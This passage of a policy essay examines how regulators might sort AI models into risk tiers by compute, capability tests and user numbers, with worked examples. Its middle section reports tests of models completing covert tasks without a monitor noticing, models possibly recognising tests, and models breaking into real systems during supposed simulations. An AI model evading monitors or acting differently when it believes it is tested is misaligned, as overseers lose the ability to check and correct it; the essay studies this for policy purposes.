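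### Capability as an upper limit on harm

Supporters of capability tiers can accept all of this and still defend the tiers as a first way to sort models by risk. Capability limits the harm a model can cause, however badly it behaves or carelessly someone configures it, so a tier based on that limit errs on the side of caution. The incidents fit this argument, since a model with no hacking skill would have done no harm with the same internet connection.

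A simple formula shows what the argument gets right:

expected harm = chance that behaviour and safeguards both fail × harm the model could then do

Suppose a regulator knows only that a model's chance of failure in a year is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If the worst a weak model could do is $1 million of damage, the expected harm is between $10 and $10,000 a year, and the regulator can reasonably ignore the uncertainty. If a strong model could do $100 billion of damage, the range is $1 million to $1 billion a year. The regulator can use a capability tier to correctly single out the strong model for attention, but not to work out where in that range its expected harm falls.

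The argument also needs a reliable measure of the limit. Training compute isn't one, since DeepSeek-V3 outperformed a model trained with more than eleven times as much. Benchmarks are better, but they only set a limit when a model fails them. In June, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on background trends and information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

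A measured limit also applies only under the conditions of the test. Better tools, more time or several hundred cooperating agents can raise it without any change to the model's parameters.

### What happens as the limit rises

Outside reviewers still rely heavily on what models can't do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of claims about misalignment, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Other claims concern behaviour, such as that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, or safeguards, such as that monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe.

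Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

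The review was fairly light. It relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. But METR (2026) had taken a similar position in May, when it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a way that led to catastrophe, even though it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In its staff survey, for example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because later tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field, suggested that the model wasn't able to.

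This supports the upper-limit argument for current models. Reviewers found large gaps in the evidence about behaviour and safeguards, but the models' limited capability made up for them. The same gaps will therefore matter much more once models are capable enough to do serious damage, and a company can't fill them by citing another year of low harm from weaker models.

The limit shows signs of rising where Anthropic's argument most depends on it. In a test of whether a model can complete a covert task without a monitoring system noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning. With similarly optimised prompts, Mythos Preview reached 15% against the weaker monitor Anthropic was using when it published that model's risk assessment. With extended reasoning, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time, and on another test of covert action it did no better than the older model.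 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 wasn't significantly more able to undermine its oversight. That seems reasonable on these figures, but the conclusion depends on the monitor improving too, so it is no longer only a claim about what the model can't do.

In the formula above, if the harm a model could do rises tenfold, the chance of failure has to fall tenfold to keep the expected harm the same. Showing that it has fallen takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials with no failures, and for once in 10,000, about 30,000. Those trials are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the four break-ins, testers had told the models they were in a simulation,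 but the models were acting on real systems, so even behaviour in a supposed test can be hard to interpret.

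## Rules that combine several measures

Developers know a model's training compute early, but it is a poor guide to danger. Tests of the finished model are a better guide but come later. Several researchers have therefore proposed rules that use more than one measure. Under an "either" rule, a model enters the upper tier if it passes any one of several thresholds. Under a "both" rule, it has to pass all of them. Adding a measure can only bring more models into the tier under an "either" rule, and can only take models out under a "both" rule.

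As written, the EU's law puts a model in the upper tier if it has either high-impact capabilities or enough reach to significantly affect the EU market, according to the recital on classification published by the European Commission. California imposes its full duties only on developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

### Compute first, then capability tests

The simplest combination uses compute to decide which models to test, then uses the test results to decide which of them stay in the tier. Bommasani suggests that thresholds based on both compute and test results might improve on existing ones.

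The developer supplies the compute figure. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a fairly reliable figure two to six weeks before training starts, once it has run small trial versions. Training then usually takes two to six months. They recommend that the developer notify the regulator when it decides how much compute to use, send more detail after training and report again when the model is final. The regulator would therefore hear about a model months before anyone could test it.

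Under this "both" rule, a model that passes the compute threshold leaves the tier if it does badly on the tests. A model below the threshold is never tested, however capable it is, so the tests can correct needless inclusions but not omissions.

The compute threshold should therefore be low. In the earlier example of 20 invented models, a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP sends ten models for testing. A perfect test would clear the five harmless ones, but the two dangerous models below the filter would never be tested. A filter at 10²⁴ FLOP sends 17 models for testing, and combined with a perfect test it would classify all 20 correctly.

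The extra testing need not cost much if the tests are simple. Running all six of Hobbhahn and colleagues' benchmarks on the seven extra models would cost at most $42,000 and take at most 126 working days, if each benchmark stays within the limits they suggest. However, those benchmarks measure general ability, and testing whether a model helps people make weapons takes much longer.

### A trigger for capability and a trigger for safety

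Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability tests with tests of harmful behaviour. It is one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published to inform work on the AI Act. Training compute plays no part in the proposal, which has two steps:

1. Every general-purpose model takes cheap tests of general ability, plus quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. These might use simulated conversations with users.
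2. A model takes more demanding safety tests, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, if it did well on the ability tests or raised a red flag on the quick ones. Models intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis take these tests regardless of ability.

A group of experts from several disciplines would set the ability threshold and decide what counts as a red flag. Vanschoren leaves open whether developers or regulators would run the tests, but wants standard procedures that make cheating difficult. The results would be available only after training.

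The first step is an "either" rule, so it could catch a weak model that manipulates people. Vanschoren would base the final classification on "a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, which leaves open whether a very capable model that passes every safety test in the second step belongs in the upper tier. Under the Act it does, because high-impact capabilities are enough on their own. The Act's answer seems better, because someone who stole the model could train away its good behaviour and keep its abilities.

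The safety tests are also much less mature than the ability tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety tests, but many cover only a narrow subject, and many include questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to send it money, but the result may not show how well it would persuade a person.

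Some of these tests may also repeat what the ability tests measure. Vanschoren's main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which Epoch's general capability index already predicts well. A regulator who added the time horizon as a second trigger would learn fairly little from it.

### Measuring generality directly

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, deal with the lower EU threshold, which decides whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as its indicator. They would instead test four kinds of ability:

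- finding relevant information
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning from examples and forming abstractions
- reasoning with logic and numbers.

Their test uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability every question demands. The tested model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it answers half the questions correctly. The calculation leaves out questions that demand a higher level of some other ability, so that a model doesn't get a low score for logic because the questions were hard to read.

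Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Confirming level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, so they would estimate the higher levels from results on easier questions. A developer or a regulator could run the test, but only on a finished model.

The regulator then has to combine the scores, and the choice of method can change the result when a model's scores are uneven. Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. Its ordinary average is 4.0, its geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) is 3.3, and its harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, is 2.5. With a cut-off of 3.5, the model counts as general-purpose only if the regulator uses the ordinary average.

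Burden and colleagues found that real models were much more even. Of the 15 models they give scores for, eight pass a cut-off of 3.5, four pass 4.0 and one passes 4.5, whichever of the three averages the regulator uses. The cut-off therefore matters far more than the formula. A regulator could instead require a pass in a set number of abilities, such as three out of four, but small changes in that number also reclassify several models.

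They don't recommend a cut-off, but they write that 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively consider general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. In their own table, however, GPT-4o averages 3.90, Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73, and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averages 4.13. A strict cut-off at 4.0 would exclude Llama from the general-purpose category, although its training took about 380 times the compute in the Commission's indicator. Llama would then escape the EU's upper tier too, because that tier covers only general-purpose models. With a badly placed cut-off, a more careful measure of generality could therefore produce stranger results than the cruder compute indicator.

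### Thresholds that move

A regulator can also keep a single measure and change the threshold regularly. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they describe three ways to keep the threshold in the right place:

- **An automatic formula.** The threshold could be a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.
- **Scheduled reviews.** The regulator could consult companies and experts, perhaps twice a year, and then adjust the number.
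- **Continuous assessment.** A permanent expert body could follow the technology and change the threshold when necessary.

In all three cases the developer measures its own compute, but under the automatic formula the regulator also needs a figure for the largest competitor. If that were Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵. An uncertain estimate would make the threshold uncertain. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP but later put its training compute only slightly below Grok 4's. If GPT-4.5 had been the largest model, the first estimate would have put the threshold at 6.4 × 10²⁴ and the second near 5 × 10²⁵.

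An automatic threshold could also move quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the threshold would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly GPT-5's estimated training compute, in about five months. GPT-5 would then leave the tier without having changed. A developer would know before training how much compute it would use, but might not know which tier its model would be in when training ended.

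Each method leaves companies some room to act strategically. A leading company could time the disclosure of a large training run to move an automatic threshold, and companies could plan releases around scheduled reviews. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment, though it requires a well-staffed regulator and leaves companies less certain about future rules. They suggest publishing the range in which the threshold is likely to fall, to help companies plan.

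They also recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP immediately, partly because the regulator can assess only a limited number of models. Their projections of how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

None of these methods settles how to classify a model when its compute and capability suggest different tiers. If better techniques let a developer build a very capable model below the threshold, Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that could bring in many older models. They prefer using other powers, such as the Commission's power to designate a model, but there is no public record of the Commission using that power on a model below the threshold.

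### Three invented models

The table below describes three invented models. The thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP for compute, 70 out of 100 for general ability and 45 million for monthly users.

*Three invented models and what a full assessment would find*

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Ability | Monthly users | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulky | 6 × 10²⁵ | 45 | 200,000 | No serious risk |
| Lean | 4 × 10²⁴ | 85 | 500,000 | Substantial help with cyberattacks |
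| Popular | 8 × 10²⁴ | 55 | 60 million | Slanted political answers that could shift public opinion |

Lean and Popular belong in the upper tier, and Bulky doesn't.

*Where each rule puts the three models*

| Rule | Bulky | Lean | Popular | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Upper (wrong) | Lower (wrong) | Lower (wrong) | 3 |
| Either compute or ability | Upper (wrong) | Upper | Lower (wrong) | 2 |
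| Both compute and ability | Lower | Lower (wrong) | Lower (wrong) | 2 |
| Any of compute, ability or users | Upper (wrong) | Upper | Upper | 1 |

The "either" and "both" rules each make two errors, but of different kinds. The "either" rule places unnecessary duties on Bulky's developer and misses one risky model, while the "both" rule spares Bulky's developer but misses two risky models. An "either" rule is therefore better when the tier requires only a notice and some tests, and a "both" rule is better when the duties are very expensive.

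A rule that dropped compute and used only ability or number of users would sort all three models correctly, but mainly because of how the example is built. It would also put a model with Popular's figures and perfectly fair answers in the upper tier, since the number of users doesn't show what a model tells them. And the regulator couldn't learn about Lean until after training, or about Popular until well after release.

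### When another measure adds information

A second measure improves a rule only if it says something about risk that the first one doesn't. Suppose that two measures each have a correlation of 0.6 with danger. Either one alone accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in danger. The best weighted sum of the two accounts for

share = 2 × 0.6² / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the two measures. If r is 0.73, the median that Epoch found between capability benchmarks, the share rises only to 42%. If r is 0.22, the median that Wang and colleagues found between safety benchmarks for agents, it rises to 59%.

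A low correlation isn't enough to make a measure useful, though. The number of letters in a model's name is probably unrelated to its compute, but it wouldn't improve a rule because it is also unrelated to danger. Safety benchmarks may have low correlations partly because each one is noisy or covers a very narrow kind of behaviour. A regulator would need evidence that a test predicts real harm before giving it much weight.

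On the evidence so far, these additions are the most likely to be both independent and relevant:

- **Number of users.** Röttger and colleagues connect wide use with risks such as bias, which even a fairly weak model can pose.
- **Behaviour.** Models with the same science score can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can hijack them.
- **Access.** A developer can monitor a model that it runs as a service, but not one that people download.
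- **Trials with people.** Amazon's model materially improved plans for radiological attacks but not for the other three kinds.

Another exam-style benchmark would probably add much less, even if its questions were about biology or hacking. Parameter count would probably also add much less if the regulator already knows the compute.

### What the extra measures cost

Each measure added to a rule can delay the decision about which tier applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can get test results only after development and measure a model's impact only after release. This limits what the law can require, because a developer that finds out after release that it is in the upper tier can't go back and follow rules about how to choose its training data.

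The cost depends on the kind of test. Running a set of general benchmarks costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and involved 153 participants. Vanschoren suggests that developers share testing facilities and that governments fund free safety benchmarks, which would help smaller companies most.

Companies also want to know in advance which rules apply to them. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that relying fully on benchmarks doesn't yet give them legal certainty. Benchmarks saturate and are soon replaced, and there is no standard way to run them. The paper supports compute as an imperfect measure for now and asks for an alternative based on capabilities. Lobbyists have an interest in predictable rules,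 but the evidence supports their claim that benchmarks saturate.

Test results also depend on elicitation. Burden and colleagues note that a calculator or web search can let a model do tasks it otherwise couldn't, so a regulator has to decide which tools to allow before comparing models. Poor elicitation can cause even an "either" rule to miss a model. For example, a faulty run in the EU benchmark study left DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, and training both took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. R1 would therefore have fallen below both the benchmark cut-off and the EU's compute threshold.

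Using more tests also produces more accidental results. If ten independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, a rule that flags a model when any one test does will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of them. If three independent tests each catch 90% of dangerous models, a rule that requires all three to flag a model will catch only 0.9³, or about 73%, of them.

### Several thresholds or one clear line

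The California report argues that lawmakers should choose measures that fit each rule's purpose. A law meant to protect startups could use revenue or the number of employees. One meant to prevent misuse could use tests of the relevant abilities, and one concerned with disruption to society could use a model's impact. The report draws a comparison with other fields, such as children's products, where US law limits lead by laboratory test because lead causes the harm.

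On this view, no single measure can work for every AI rule, because the rules are meant to prevent different things. Compute alone is also a weak measure because models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of it, and because it doesn't account for how people use a model. The report calls risk tests and measures of impact promising, but says that experts haven't agreed which tests to trust and that developers of open models may not know who uses them.

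The case for a single clear threshold starts from those admissions. The report warns that a law can stall while people argue about how to measure something, and it accepts that compute has fairly authoritative methods of measurement. A company can use one published number to work out whether a rule applies, plan for it before spending heavily on training, and expect the rule to apply to its competitors in the same way. A combined rule gives the company more results to dispute and the regulator more chances to make exceptions. When the California group asked for comments on its draft, people disagreed about whether compute thresholds were necessary, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged serious flaws.

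A single compute threshold makes most sense for duties that must begin before training ends, such as notifying a regulator and protecting a model's parameters. Heim and Koessler similarly defend using compute to choose models for closer scrutiny. The argument is weaker for release decisions, because by then the developer can test the finished model instead of estimating its abilities from training compute. A law could use a low compute threshold for the early duties and base the later ones on test results, with a separate provision for capable models that fall below the threshold.

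The California report recommends that lawmakers make it possible to replace both the measures they choose and the threshold numbers. The European Commission already has some of this power, while California would need a new law.
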